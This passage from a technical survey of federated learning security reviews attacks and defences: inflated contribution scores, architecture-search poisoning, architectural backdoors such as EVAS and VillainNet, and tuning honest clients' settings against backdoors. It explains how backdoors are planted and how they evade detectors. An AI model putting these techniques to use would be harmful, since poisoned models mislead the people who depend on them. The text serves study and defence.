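| GTG-Shapley, even data | 0.0023 (103%) | 0.0044 (236%) |
| GTG-Shapley, heterogeneous data | 0.0237 (58%) | 0.0198 (39%) |

The largest percentage increases come from very small starting scores. A client whose score rose by 0.0037, or 2,120%, started at about 0.0002, and the percentage varied greatly between repetitions. The increase could still matter if payments are proportional to the scores. If five clients each start at 0.0002 and one gains 0.0037, its share of the money rises from 20% to about 83%.

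Whether this is an attack is debatable. The client raises its score by improving the model, and Pejo and colleagues say that the client deserves the higher score by the agreed measure. But the client fitted its update to the validation data, so the improvement may be smaller for the people who use the model. The attack also needed the full validation set, which the server could keep secret or replace after each round.

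In the second attack, the client tried to lower a competitor's score while limiting the damage to the shared model. This needed only 1% to 3% of the validation set. With heterogeneous data, the competitor's score changed significantly in every test on the census records and on clothing pictures. When the clients had similar data, most of the changes on the census records were not significant, because it is hard to harm only one client. The attacker's own score fell by more than the competitor's in every case. Over many rounds, the attack also damaged the shared model so much that the server could detect it by monitoring the loss.

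Contribution scores can be misleading even without such attacks. Pejo and colleagues gave five clients increasing amounts of label noise, from none for the first to completely random labels for the fifth. With plain averaging, GTG-Shapley gave the first client 0.203 and the fifth 0.189, but it gave the highest score, 0.218, to the fourth, which had random labels on three quarters of its data. A score based on the angle between a client's update and the average ranked the clients correctly. However, Pejo and colleagues cite an earlier attack, ACE, in which a client without good data inflated that kind of score by predicting the next shared model.

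Some proposed systems also use contribution scores to weight updates. An inflated score would then give a client more influence over the model as well as more money, and the client could use that influence to poison the model in later rounds.

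## Architectures that automated search leaves weak or backdoored

Architecture search can leave a federation with a vulnerable network even when every client reports honest scores. Researchers have made three separate claims about this:

1. Search tends to pick networks that are easier to attack than hand-designed ones, even with no attacker present.
2. An attacker can poison the data used in the search so that it picks a worse network.
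3. An attacker can publish an architecture with a built-in weakness that remains after the victim trains it on clean data.

Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. The experiments behind all three used centralized data, so the claims may not hold for federated search.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang, Xi and colleagues, 2021) compared networks from ten search methods with seven hand-designed networks, such as ResNet and DenseNet. The search methods included one that drew networks at random and DARTS, the gradient-based method behind FedNAS. All the networks were trained the same way on three sets of small images. On CIFAR-10, the searched networks were slightly more accurate, at 96.7% to 97.2% compared with 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed ones.

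The searched networks were also easier to attack. To test evasion, Pang, Xi and colleagues used projected gradient descent to alter 1,000 images, pushing each towards a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on the searched networks more than 90% of the time when the chosen class was the one the network ranked second, and more than 75% when it was the one ranked last. It succeeded less often on the hand-designed networks, but the gap narrowed as the researchers allowed larger changes, because the success rate then approached 100% on both groups.

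The searched networks also tended to fail on the same images. More than 300 of the 1,000 images fooled seven searched networks, while fewer than ten fooled seven hand-designed ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because there were only seven hand-designed networks and an image had to fool all of them.

The other attacks gave similar results. With random labels on 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images, the searched networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor with an optimised trigger reached almost 100% success on most searched networks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three points. Searched networks were also easier to copy by querying them, and it was easier to work out which images they had trained on. Copying by query matters less in federated learning, where clients receive the model anyway.

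### Why search might favour vulnerable networks

Fully training every candidate would take too long, so most search methods judge a network after very little training. DARTS, for example, takes a single training step before each update to the architecture weights. Pang, Xi and colleagues argue that this favours networks that learn quickly at the start, and that such networks have two properties that also help attackers.

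One is a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes slowly from place to place. Suppose the gradient at an input has length $g$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A step of length $s$ along the gradient then raises the model's error by at least

$$g\,s - \frac{L s^2}{2}$$

With $g = 2$ and $s = 0.1$, the guaranteed increase is 0.195 if $L = 1$ and zero if $L = 40$. On a rough surface, the gradient direction can soon stop being useful to the attacker.

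The other property is low gradient variance. If $g$ is now the gradient computed from a randomly chosen example, its variance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert^2$$

When gradient variance is low, a few examples are enough to find a good direction for training, so the network easily fits its training data, including any poisoned examples. Before training, the searched networks had a gradient variance more than 100 times smaller than the hand-designed networks did. It rose during training, while the variance of the hand-designed networks hardly changed.

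The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. The 100-fold difference existed before training, so it explains fast learning better than evasion, which targets the trained network. A rough loss may also cause gradient-based attacks to miss weaknesses that are still there. Pang, Xi and colleagues also tried an attack that could only query the network, but that attack estimated gradients from the network's outputs. An attack that did not use gradients would be a better check.

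### Deeper networks and fewer skip connections

Most of the searched networks repeat a small block of operations called a cell. These cells were wide and shallow, with fewer than three connections on average along the longest path from input to output. Many also had several skip connections, which give gradients a direct route through the network. Pang, Xi and colleagues therefore made the DARTS cell deeper, replaced its skip connections with convolutions, or did both. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10.

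| Network | Evasion, second guess | Evasion, least likely class | Backdoor success | Accuracy lost to the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 2.7 points |
| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 4.6 points |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 3.0 points |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 4.6 points |

The changes helped, but most attacks still succeeded. The changes also made the network more vulnerable to wrong training labels, perhaps because a deeper network is harder to fit even to correct ones. Adversarial training made the DARTS network about as robust as the hand-designed networks, but the network from DrNAS, another search method, remained behind in both accuracy and robustness.

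These results are now mainly of historical interest. The search methods date from 2018 to 2021 and build image networks from repeated cells. Pang, Xi and colleagues mention that a study by Devaguptapu and colleagues from the same period also found searched networks more vulnerable to evasion. A newer method that trains its candidates for longer, or builds them from other parts, might not share this weakness.

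### Poisoning the data used in the search

Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, tried to make DARTS choose a bad network. To find out how bad the result could be, they first reversed the search to look for the highest error instead of the lowest. The reversed search filled the main cell almost entirely with pooling operations and used no convolutions there. After normal training on CIFAR-10, the resulting networks reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for ordinary DARTS and 96.9% for networks drawn at random. The worst architectures they found were therefore within four points of ordinary DARTS, which was only 0.3 points better than random choice.

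They then designed an attack that alters some training images slightly but keeps the correct labels. Let $\alpha_o$ be the architecture weight of operation $o$, and let $s_o$ be −1 for a convolution and +1 for anything else. The attacker adjusts the images to minimise

$$\sum_o s_o \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o}$$

where $L$ is the model's error on those images. Gradient descent raises a weight when its derivative is negative and lowers it when the derivative is positive. The altered images should therefore strengthen pooling and skip connections and weaken convolutions. The attacker knew the search algorithm and the list of operations.

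The researchers compared this attack with random noise on the images and with random wrong labels. After each search, they trained the chosen network on clean data, so that any loss of accuracy came from the architecture alone. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Poisoned share of the data | Tailored attack | Random noise | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.07% | 97.15% | 97.05% |
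| 5% | 97.07% | 97.19% | 96.20% |
| 10% | 97.18% | 97.06% | 96.37% |

The tailored attack was no more effective than random label noise. Randomly mislabeling 5% of the data lowered performance by one point, about three times the search's gain over a random choice. Results also varied more between runs with wrong labels, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

Coalson and colleagues think the tailored attack failed partly because clean images push the search toward convolutions and greatly outnumber the poisoned ones. The attacker also has to prepare the poisoned images on its own copies of the search network, whose parameters differ from the victim's. Mislabelling images avoids both problems because it only has to make the task more confusing. The worst network it produced had a single convolution in its main cell and skip connections everywhere else.

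The journal version, *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to four search algorithms and four poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy again fell only slightly, even when the attacker could poison a large share of the data. But people use these algorithms to gain a few percentage points, and poisoning could remove much of that gain. Algorithms that train candidate networks during the search were the least robust. Those that score networks without training them were the most robust, but the networks they chose performed about as well as random ones, so poisoning had little gain to remove.

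Whether the search counts as robust therefore depends on what the damage is compared with. An operator who used a lot of computation to gain one point could lose the whole gain, but an attacker who wants to ruin a model can do far more damage by poisoning its training than by attacking the search.

However, the 2024 experiments measured only accuracy, so they do not show whether a poisoned search also picks networks that are easier to fool. It might, because the wrong labels led to a network full of skip connections, which Pang, Xi and colleagues associate with easier evasion.

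The journal version also found that search can improve accuracy even when run on unrelated data, such as MNIST's handwritten digits for a network that will classify photographs. A federation might therefore search on public images and use the clients only to train the chosen network, which would keep malicious clients out of the search.

### EVAS and backdoors in the architecture

Because architecture search takes a lot of computation, many users may instead adopt an architecture that someone else has published. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed an attack for this situation, EVAS, in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*. The attacker supplies the architecture but never touches the data or the parameters, and the victim trains the model on clean data.

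EVAS uses a second network, the trigger generator, to compute a different trigger pattern for each picture. The attacker searches for an architecture that makes the generator easy to train, whatever random parameters the victim starts from.

Testing this by training every candidate would be slow, so EVAS uses a quick estimate. It measures how the output of an untrained model responds to each parameter of the generator and summarises the responses in a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. It then computes the ratio of the matrix's largest and smallest eigenvalues:

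$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

A high ratio means the generator would learn some things much more slowly than others. Among 900 random architectures, those with low ratios had much higher attack success rates, while accuracy on ordinary pictures depended little on the ratio.

The search begins with a pool of random architectures. At each step it draws a few of them, copies the one with the lowest ratio, changes one operation in the copy, and replaces the oldest architecture in the pool with the modified copy. Only 15,625 architectures are possible, because each of six connections can use one of five operations.

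Pang, Li and colleagues compared one architecture found this way with ResNet18 and two random architectures. They trained a trigger generator for each trained model. In a further test, they kept the generator but retrained the model on clean data from a new random initialization.

| Attack success rate | EVAS | ResNet18 | Random 1 | Random 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original model | 81.5% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
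| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned on clean data | 74.4% | 53.9% | 45.8% | 45.2% |
| CIFAR-10, retrained from scratch | 64.6% | 31.2% | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-100, original model | 61.0% | 53.5% | 42.4% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100, retrained from scratch | 49.5% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 39.2% |

The backdoor largely survived retraining, which would remove an ordinary backdoor stored in the parameters. But the attack also worked quite often on untampered networks, because a generator trained against a finished model produces something close to adversarial examples. After retraining, the malicious architecture added 20 to 33 percentage points to the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 14 on CIFAR-100. The rest of the success rate came from evasion that would have worked anyway. When the attacker could also poison the fine-tuning data, one poisoned example in 10,000 could raise the success rate to about 100%.

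Three existing defences did little against EVAS:

- Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger, flags a class with a score above 2. The attacker's classes scored between 0.6 and 0.9.
- STRIP blends each input with a clean picture and checks whether the prediction remains suspiciously stable. Its scores were between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.
- Fine-Pruning removes rarely used parts of the network and then fine-tunes it. It lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 72.6% and ordinary accuracy from 94.3% to 90.5%. On a small version of ImageNet, the success rate fell further, from 55.8% to 32.6%.

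The first two defences were a poor match for the attack because they assume that one trigger works on many pictures, while the attack computes a separate pattern for each picture. Adversarial training would be a more natural defence, but it was not among the three.

The results also suggest that a user could often remove most of the added weakness by making a few random changes to a downloaded architecture, unless the attacker had looked for one whose variants were also weak. Pang, Li and colleagues did not discuss this defence, but they measured 32 variants of the architecture that differed only in whether five connections used small or large convolutions. The attack succeeded 87% of the time on the weakest variant. Changing one of that variant's convolutions from large to small reduced this to 54% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point. Only one other variant exceeded 70%.

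The victim also needs a reason to choose the architecture. ResNet18 was about two points more accurate on CIFAR-10 and almost seven points more accurate on CIFAR-100, so a user comparing accuracy would have chosen ResNet18.

### VillainNet and backdoors in one subnetwork

Some systems keep many network structures available after training. A supernet is a large network containing many smaller subnetworks that share its parameters. The device running it picks a subnetwork to suit current conditions. A self-driving car might use a large, accurate one when driving slowly in a storm and a smaller, faster one in sunshine.

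*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) showed how to plant a backdoor that works only when the device selects a particular subnetwork. Unlike EVAS, VillainNet stores the backdoor in the shared parameters, so training from scratch on clean data should remove it. But training a supernet can take more than a thousand GPU hours, so organizations share trained ones. An attacker could plant the backdoor by tampering with a shared supernet, working inside the company that trains it, or breaking into the training servers.

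Sharing parameters makes the attack difficult, because a backdoor planted in one subnetwork spreads to the others. VillainNet counteracts this during training. Let $x$ be a picture with the trigger, $y$ its correct label and $\tilde{y}$ the attacker's label. The target subnetwork $a$ learns to give the attacker's label, while a randomly drawn subnetwork $b$ learns to give the correct one:

$$p\,L_a(x, \tilde{y}) + \delta(a,b)\,L_b(x, y)$$

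Here $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the two subnetworks' errors, $p$ sets the strength of the backdoor, and $\delta$ depends on how the subnetworks compare. If $\delta$ is the difference in how much computation they need, subnetworks that need similar amounts receive little correction, so the backdoor can spread among them. This can help an attacker who knows roughly how large a subnetwork the car will use in a storm, but not which one.

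Another version of $\delta$ uses the share of the target's parameters that the other subnetwork also contains. Oygenblik and colleagues call this share a distance, but it grows as the overlap increases. This version therefore applies the strongest correction to the subnetworks that overlap most with the target, which may explain why it often confined the backdoor best.

In the main tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the backdoor's success rate in the target subnetwork ranged from 75.0% to 99.9%. The next table gives results for one supernet on traffic signs. Oygenblik and colleagues drew 1,000 subnetworks at random and counted one as detectable if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above the normal level.

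| Target and measure | Success in the target | Highest success in the sample | Detectable subnetworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning of the whole supernet | Not applicable | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| Smallest, computation | 76.3% | 19.7% | 44 |
| Smallest, shared parameters | 83.1% | 18.3% | 13 |
| Medium, computation | 91.5% | 46.1% | 67 |
| Medium, shared parameters | 92.2% | 38.6% | 28 |
| Largest, computation | 80.6% | 8.5% | 66 |
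| Largest, shared parameters | 99.4% | 11.1% | 4 |

From such counts, Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that a defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find the attack, and 250 in the hardest case. These numbers are probably too low for a defender who tests at random, because measuring an attack success rate requires the trigger. When the attack targeted the largest subnetwork and compared computation, 66 subnetworks counted as detectable even though the backdoor worked at most 8.5% of the time in any of them, which a defender who did not know the trigger would hardly notice.

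But the defender only has to test the subnetworks that the device uses. A supernet can contain $10^{19}$ subnetworks, yet a car with three driving modes may use only three of them. The backdoor is harmless unless the car selects the target subnetwork, so testing those three with an ordinary backdoor detector would cover the attack. Testing is harder when the device chooses freely among a very large number of subnetworks, which is a reason to limit the choice to a short list.

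### Architecture weights in a federation

None of these experiments attacked a federated search. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that malicious clients could plant a backdoor in a shared supernet through their updates, but in 2025 they knew of no documented case. The claims below about federated search are therefore inferences.

In a system like FedNAS, a malicious client can send any changes it likes to the architecture weights, so it does not need the misleading images used in the tailored attack on DARTS.

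In the earlier example, the architecture weights were 1.61 for a convolution, 1.10 for max pooling and 0.69 for a skip connection. If ten clients' updates count equally and the nine honest clients leave these values unchanged, one malicious client can send a change of +9.3 for the skip connection. Averaging reduces the change to +0.93, which still raises the skip connection's weight to 1.62, so the final network uses it instead of the convolution.

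The median or trimmed mean would stop this if the server applied it to the architecture weights as well as the ordinary parameters, but smaller shifts could still add up. With the A Little Is Enough attack, 12 malicious clients among 50 move a median by about 0.34 standard deviations. If honest changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, the attackers can lower the convolution's weight and raise the skip connection's by 0.034 each per round. They would close the gap of 0.92 in 14 rounds, unless honest clients pushed the other way, and might need only one round when two operations are nearly tied.

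Rules that compare whole updates, such as Krum, offer less protection because a large change to a few parameters hardly affects the distance between updates. DARTS has only 224 architecture weights (eight operations on 14 connections in each of two cells), while the network may have millions of ordinary parameters. A server could avoid this problem by checking the architecture weights separately, although heterogeneous data would limit that check too.

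The likely loss of accuracy is small if the server trains the chosen network from scratch with a sound aggregation rule. In the experiments by Coalson and colleagues, even the reversed search reduced accuracy by less than four points. The attacker would gain more if the chosen network were also easier to fool, but this may make little difference to an attacker who is a client, because clients already have the model and can easily fool an undefended one even without a weaker architecture. A weaker architecture would matter more if the attacker is an outsider or the federation uses adversarial training.

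Federated search could also strengthen the preference for architectures that learn quickly, which Pang, Xi and colleagues describe, because slow communication gives the server a reason to judge candidates after very few rounds. However, low gradient variance might make honest updates more alike, which would make malicious updates harder to disguise. Neither effect is certain, because the measurements compared examples from one dataset rather than clients with different data.

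### Checking a supplied search space

Clients choose from a list of operations supplied by whoever runs the server, who may have taken it from a paper or a software library. *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, a short student paper, describes an attack on such a list. Adding just two carefully designed but useless operations made the search method ENAS choose networks with higher error rates. The attack does not depend on the training data, so inspecting the clients' data or updates would not reveal it.

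Someone therefore has to check the list before the search starts, and in a federation the operator is the natural choice. Agents that write the training program, such as Helmsman's, may take an architecture from a web page that no person has examined. An architecture made by EVAS would pass Helmsman's checks because it trains normally.

The operator can compare the chosen network with a few random ones from the same list. If the chosen network is no more accurate, either the search did not work or somebody interfered with it. To look for a weakness like the one in EVAS, the operator could train one trigger generator against the supplied architecture and another against a familiar network, then compare their success rates. On CIFAR-10 this would have given 81.5% for EVAS and 59.7% for ResNet18. The test needs only public data, so the operator can run it before any client takes part.

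## Tuning honest clients' settings against backdoors

The server normally chooses the learning rate, batch size, number of local epochs, momentum and weight decay for all clients. Malicious clients can ignore these settings, but honest clients follow them, and their training erases backdoors. Lachnit and Karame found in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) that changing only the honest clients' settings can reduce how long a backdoor lasts from a thousand rounds to fewer than twenty.

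### Settings in earlier attack studies

Lachnit and Karame collected backdoor papers from leading conferences between 2019 and 2024 and kept the 15 that attacked classifiers and had public code. Researchers seem to have chosen the honest clients' settings out of habit. Honest clients trained for two local epochs in 12 of the 14 papers that gave a number, and their momentum was almost always 0.9. Malicious clients trained for one to 15 epochs, which suggests that researchers had tuned the attackers more carefully. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also reports severe inconsistencies between studies' experimental settings.

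The honest learning rate varied more, and in some papers it changed during training. In A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger against simulated unlearning, the honest rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame repeated the experiment with a constant honest rate of 0.02, changing nothing else. The attack success rate after the attack fell by about 42%, and the lifespan, the time the success rate stays above 50%, fell by up to 79%. Part of A3FL's persistence therefore evidently came from honest clients that had almost stopped learning. The constant rate also reduced main-task accuracy by up to 9.7%.

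Neurotoxin's settings for CIFAR-10 were similar. By round 2,000, honest clients used a learning rate of 0.0001, while malicious clients used 0.02, 200 times higher. Operators normally lower the rate late in training because large steps prevent a model from converging. An operator who does this could therefore help an attacker unintentionally.

### Why honest training weakens a backdoor

Lachnit and Karame treat the federation as two groups. Let $\alpha$ be the malicious share, $F_h$ the error on honest data, $F_m$ the error on the backdoor task, and $\eta_h$ and $\eta_m$ the two groups' learning rates. If each client takes one step per round, the shared model changes as follows:

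$$w_t = w_{t-1} - (1-\alpha)\,\eta_h \nabla F_h(w_{t-1}) - \alpha\,\eta_m \nabla F_m(w_{t-1})$$

When the two gradients have equal length and opposite directions, the malicious updates outweigh the honest ones if $\alpha\eta_m$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)\eta_h$. With 10% malicious clients, the attacker needs more than nine times the honest learning rate. Doubling the honest rate doubles the rate the attacker needs, but the attacker can double its own rate too, so this condition alone does not limit the attack.

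However, Lachnit and Karame found a limit when they applied the equation to a very small network. Raising the malicious rate helped less and less, and the honest rate determined how far the attacker could get. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose one parameter carries the backdoor, honest data pull it towards 0 and the attacker's data pull it towards 1. In each round, an honest client covers a share $h$ of the distance to 0, and a malicious client covers a share $m$ of the distance to 1. With 10% malicious clients, the parameter settles at

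$$\frac{0.1\,m}{0.1\,m + 0.9\,h}$$

| Distance an honest client covers ($h$) | Final value if $m$ = 10% | Final value if $m$ = 100% | Rounds to halve it after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 69 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 7 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.22 | 2 |

A malicious client cannot do better than 100% unless it enlarges its update, as in model replacement. Once the attack ends, only $h$ matters.

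The learning rate sets the length of each step, while batch size and local epochs set the number of steps. Counting only full batches, a client with 500 pictures takes 14 steps with two epochs and batches of 64, but 150 with ten epochs and batches of 32. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step. If the gradient stays the same, steps can grow to ten times their original length with momentum 0.9 and to 100 times with 0.99.

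Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Training on honest data restores the parameters that the main task needs, but not those that serve only the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame also argue that high learning rates and small batches make a network less likely to memorise unusual examples, including poisoned ones. The same settings also strengthen the honest updates, so it is hard to tell how much the reduced memorisation contributes to the defence.

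### The effect of each setting

Lachnit and Karame tested four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Each training round used ten of the 100 clients. Besides A3FL, they tested Chameleon, which makes poisoned images resemble the target class inside the network; DarkFed, which needs no real training data; and FCBA, which trains on combinations of trigger pieces. Each attack began after 1,000 rounds and lasted 200, and training continued for another 4,000.

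For each honest setting, they tried several malicious settings and recorded the attacker's highest success rate. The table shows how many percentage points that rate fell when they changed one honest setting.

| Change in honest setting | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Reduction in A3FL's lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.05 to 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 87% |
| Local epochs, 2 to 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | Over 91% |
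| Batch size, 128 to 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Not comparable | Over 70% |
| Momentum, 0.8 to 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 47% |
| Weight decay, 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 96% |

Stronger weight decay hardly affected A3FL's success while malicious clients were active, but it nearly eliminated the backdoor's lifespan after they stopped. Of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues examined, 12 would have missed this effect because they did not measure how a backdoor fades once only honest clients remain.

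Setting momentum to 0.99 lowered main-task accuracy by up to 24.8 points, and momentum had no significant effect on the backdoor in a regression. A learning rate of 0.2 made the model much more resistant to the backdoor than 0.05 did, with about the same accuracy. Clients also need to use the same settings. When each client drew its own at random, training failed in four of six tests.

### What an adaptive attacker can recover

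After testing 24 combinations of settings, Lachnit and Karame recommend a learning rate of 0.15 that decays by 0.1% per round, momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005, ten local epochs and batches of 32. They assume the attacker sees these settings and adjusts its own. A greedy attacker picks the best malicious value for each setting separately. A stronger attacker searches for the best combination with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most successful candidates.

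Without any other defence, A3FL's average success rate during the attack was 95.6% with the original settings. The paper's main claim is that tuning lowers this rate by up to 20.9 percentage points and the backdoor's lifespan by 98.6%, while reducing main-task accuracy by 2.9 points. These figures match the results for the stronger attacker when it must keep the loss of accuracy within five points. Without that restriction, the attacker's success rate fell by only 10.3 points, to about 85%, though main-task accuracy was about seven points below its original level. The lifespan fell from 1,000 rounds to 14 with the restriction and to three without it. The original lifespan may have been longer, because these tests followed the model for only 1,000 rounds after the attack.

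Tuning therefore does much less to prevent A3FL's backdoor than to remove it later. If an operator released the model during the attack, the trigger would still work at least three times out of four.

The next table shows the stronger attacker's results with the recommended settings, after the results from the original settings.

| Attack and server's rule | Attack success during attack | Lifespan in rounds | Main-task accuracy |
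|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL, FoolsGold | 95.0% → 72.8% | 994 → 8 | 85.4% → 85.5% |
| A3FL, Multi-Krum | 83.1% → 57.4% | 354 → 0 | 87.2% → 83.7% |
| A3FL, Krum | 15.7% → 57.4% | 0 → 0 | 73.8% → 55.2% |
| Chameleon, averaging | 72.3% → 12.3% | 312 → 0 | 88.9% → 84.7% |
| Chameleon, FoolsGold | 71.5% → 11.6% | 383 → 0 | 88.6% → 85.4% |
| Chameleon, Bulyan | 9.5% → 27.3% | 0 → 0 | 88.4% → 82.1% |

Chameleon fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Krum and Bulyan did worse than before, but the attacker had also improved. These comparisons do not include the improved attacker against the honest clients' original settings, so the tuning may not be why the two defenses did worse.

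Averages across attacks can also mislead. Lachnit and Karame report that tuning without a defence lowered attack success by 31.3 points on average. This includes FCBA, whose success fell from 52.6% to 3.4% because the model collapsed to 11.6% main-task accuracy during the attack. Without FCBA, the average is about 25 points. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study of federated detectors for network intrusions, found a similar problem on one dataset, where plain averaging looked resistant only because the classifier was weak. In that study, going from three random seeds to six also raised the attack success rate against one defence from 0.36 to 0.48. Lachnit and Karame's main tables give no spread across seeds, so small differences in them may be due to chance.

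They also say that the recommended settings add no computational overhead, because the model reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds instead of 247. But each selected client trains for ten epochs per round instead of two, so the total is 1,640 epochs per client slot instead of 494, more than three times the computation. Fewer rounds with more local training may suit hospitals, or phones with slow connections, but not phones with weak processors.

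### Beyond the main image experiments

The effect of the learning rate also appeared with two larger networks and with Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 200 classes, although Lachnit and Karame tested only FCBA there. On Tiny-ImageNet, the highest learning rate lowered main-task accuracy by up to 20.8 points, so the exact settings do not carry over. Lachnit and Karame experimented only with image classification and warn that settings may have different effects in language models and other generative models.

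IBA, which computes a separate trigger for each picture, was an exception. For every learning rate used by honest clients, some learning rate for malicious clients kept the attack's success rate above 50% for all 4,000 remaining rounds. Lachnit and Karame explain that IBA is partly an evasion attack, and that erasing the backdoor does not stop evasion.

Two other studies bear on this finding, though neither repeats the experiment. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) attacks vertical federated learning, the setting in the earlier example of a bank and a payments company. The attack became more successful as the learning rate rose, because it relies on a good model. Batch size made little difference. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), the server plants the backdoor in a federated language model, and the attack worked with every number of client training steps and every batch size tested.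 Neither result contradicts Lachnit and Karame, but both show that an operator cannot assume larger honest steps always help.

Fixed settings also remain common. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for federations without a central server, uses a default learning rate of 0.01 and varies the share of malicious participants and the heterogeneity. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) uses a default learning rate of 0.05 and two local iterations. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) defends shared defaults, arguing that the party in charge cannot tune for every dataset in practice. If so, results with default settings may describe many real systems well, even if they exaggerate what an attacker could do against a tuned system.

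### Tuning for accuracy and robustness

An automated tuner that compares only accuracy could choose a learning rate of either 0.05 or 0.2, since both give about the same accuracy. It might even choose a vulnerable configuration because it is slightly more accurate on ordinary inputs. A tuner that also counts processor time, such as AutoFL, would be more likely to choose few local epochs.

To include robustness, the tuner has to simulate an attack on each configuration. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, poison a small part of the training data themselves and search for settings with a high value of

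$$a \cdot \text{accuracy} - (1-a) \cdot \text{attack success rate}$$

where $a$ is the weight on accuracy. The following three configurations are invented to show the choice.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Simulated attack success | Score, $a$ = 0.98 | Score, $a$ = 0.9 | Score, $a$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 90% | **84.4** | 70.2 | −1.0 |
| B | 86% | 35% | 83.6 | **73.9** | 25.5 |
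| C | 80% | 20% | 78.0 | 70.0 | **30.0** |

None of the three configurations is better than another on both measures, so the choice depends on the weight given to each measure. An operator may find it easier to set a limit on lost accuracy, as Lachnit and Karame do, and take the most robust configuration within it. With a limit of three points below the best accuracy, for example, that configuration would be B.

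In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's federated test on CIFAR-10, settings chosen to resist backdoors raised the share of participants an attacker had to compromise from 4% to 9% and lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 67.4%. The malicious clients could falsify only their data, and they trained with the same settings as everyone else. Lachnit and Karame object that real attackers can change their own settings in response.

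The search also takes a lot of computation. In the centralized experiments, its second stage alone required training 360 models, far too many to train one after another on phones. An operator could instead run the search on public data, as Kuo and colleagues suggest for ordinary tuning.

### Overfitting to the simulated attack

A tuner can find settings that stop the simulated attack but few others. If another attack succeeds 90% of the time under both settings A and B, choosing B over A lowers accuracy by two points without reducing that attack's success rate.

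Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov try to avoid this by simulating a very easy backdoor, a pattern that covers 5% of every input. They argue that an even easier one would need a trigger so large that it could fool an unpoisoned model anyway. In centralized training on CIFAR-10, tuning raised the amount of poisoned data this backdoor needed by a factor of 5.3. For four more realistic backdoors the factor was between 2.7 and 3.7, so much of the protection carried over. They exclude triggers computed from the model, but any selected client in a federation can compute such a trigger, as A3FL does.

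The gap is larger in Lachnit and Karame's results. They chose their recommended settings using the greedy attacker, which reached 52.5% with A3FL against FoolsGold. The stronger attacker reached 72.8%, undoing nearly half of the apparent improvement. Against Krum, the greedy attacker reached 7.5% and the stronger one 57.4%, so tuning against the greedy attacker would have made Krum's protection look almost perfect.

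The timing of poisoning also affects how long a backdoor lasts. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), a backdoor from continuous poisoning took 53 rounds to settle below 25% success after the attack, while one from occasional poisoning took 250. A tuner that simulates only continuous attacks could therefore underestimate how long a backdoor will last. Using several attacks for tuning and keeping another for the final test would reveal some of these errors. It would not cover attacks nobody has invented yet, and Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hammer and Anvil* that no backdoor defence has remained effective over time.

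Settings that resist backdoors can also lower accuracy on rare, honest examples, because both a backdoor and a rare group of examples are patterns in a small part of the data. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures from CIFAR-10, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. In a federation, the rare examples may all belong to one hospital, so the tuner should also check accuracy for each client or class, since the loss may not show in the average.

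## Defences when the server cannot see individual updates

The median, Krum, FLTrust and the backdoor filters all require access to each client's update. Secure aggregation hides these updates from the server to protect clients' privacy, so an operator who uses it loses most of the defences against poisoning.

### How secure aggregation works

Suppose three clients want to add up their updates to one parameter without showing them to the server. The updates are 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits are kept. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

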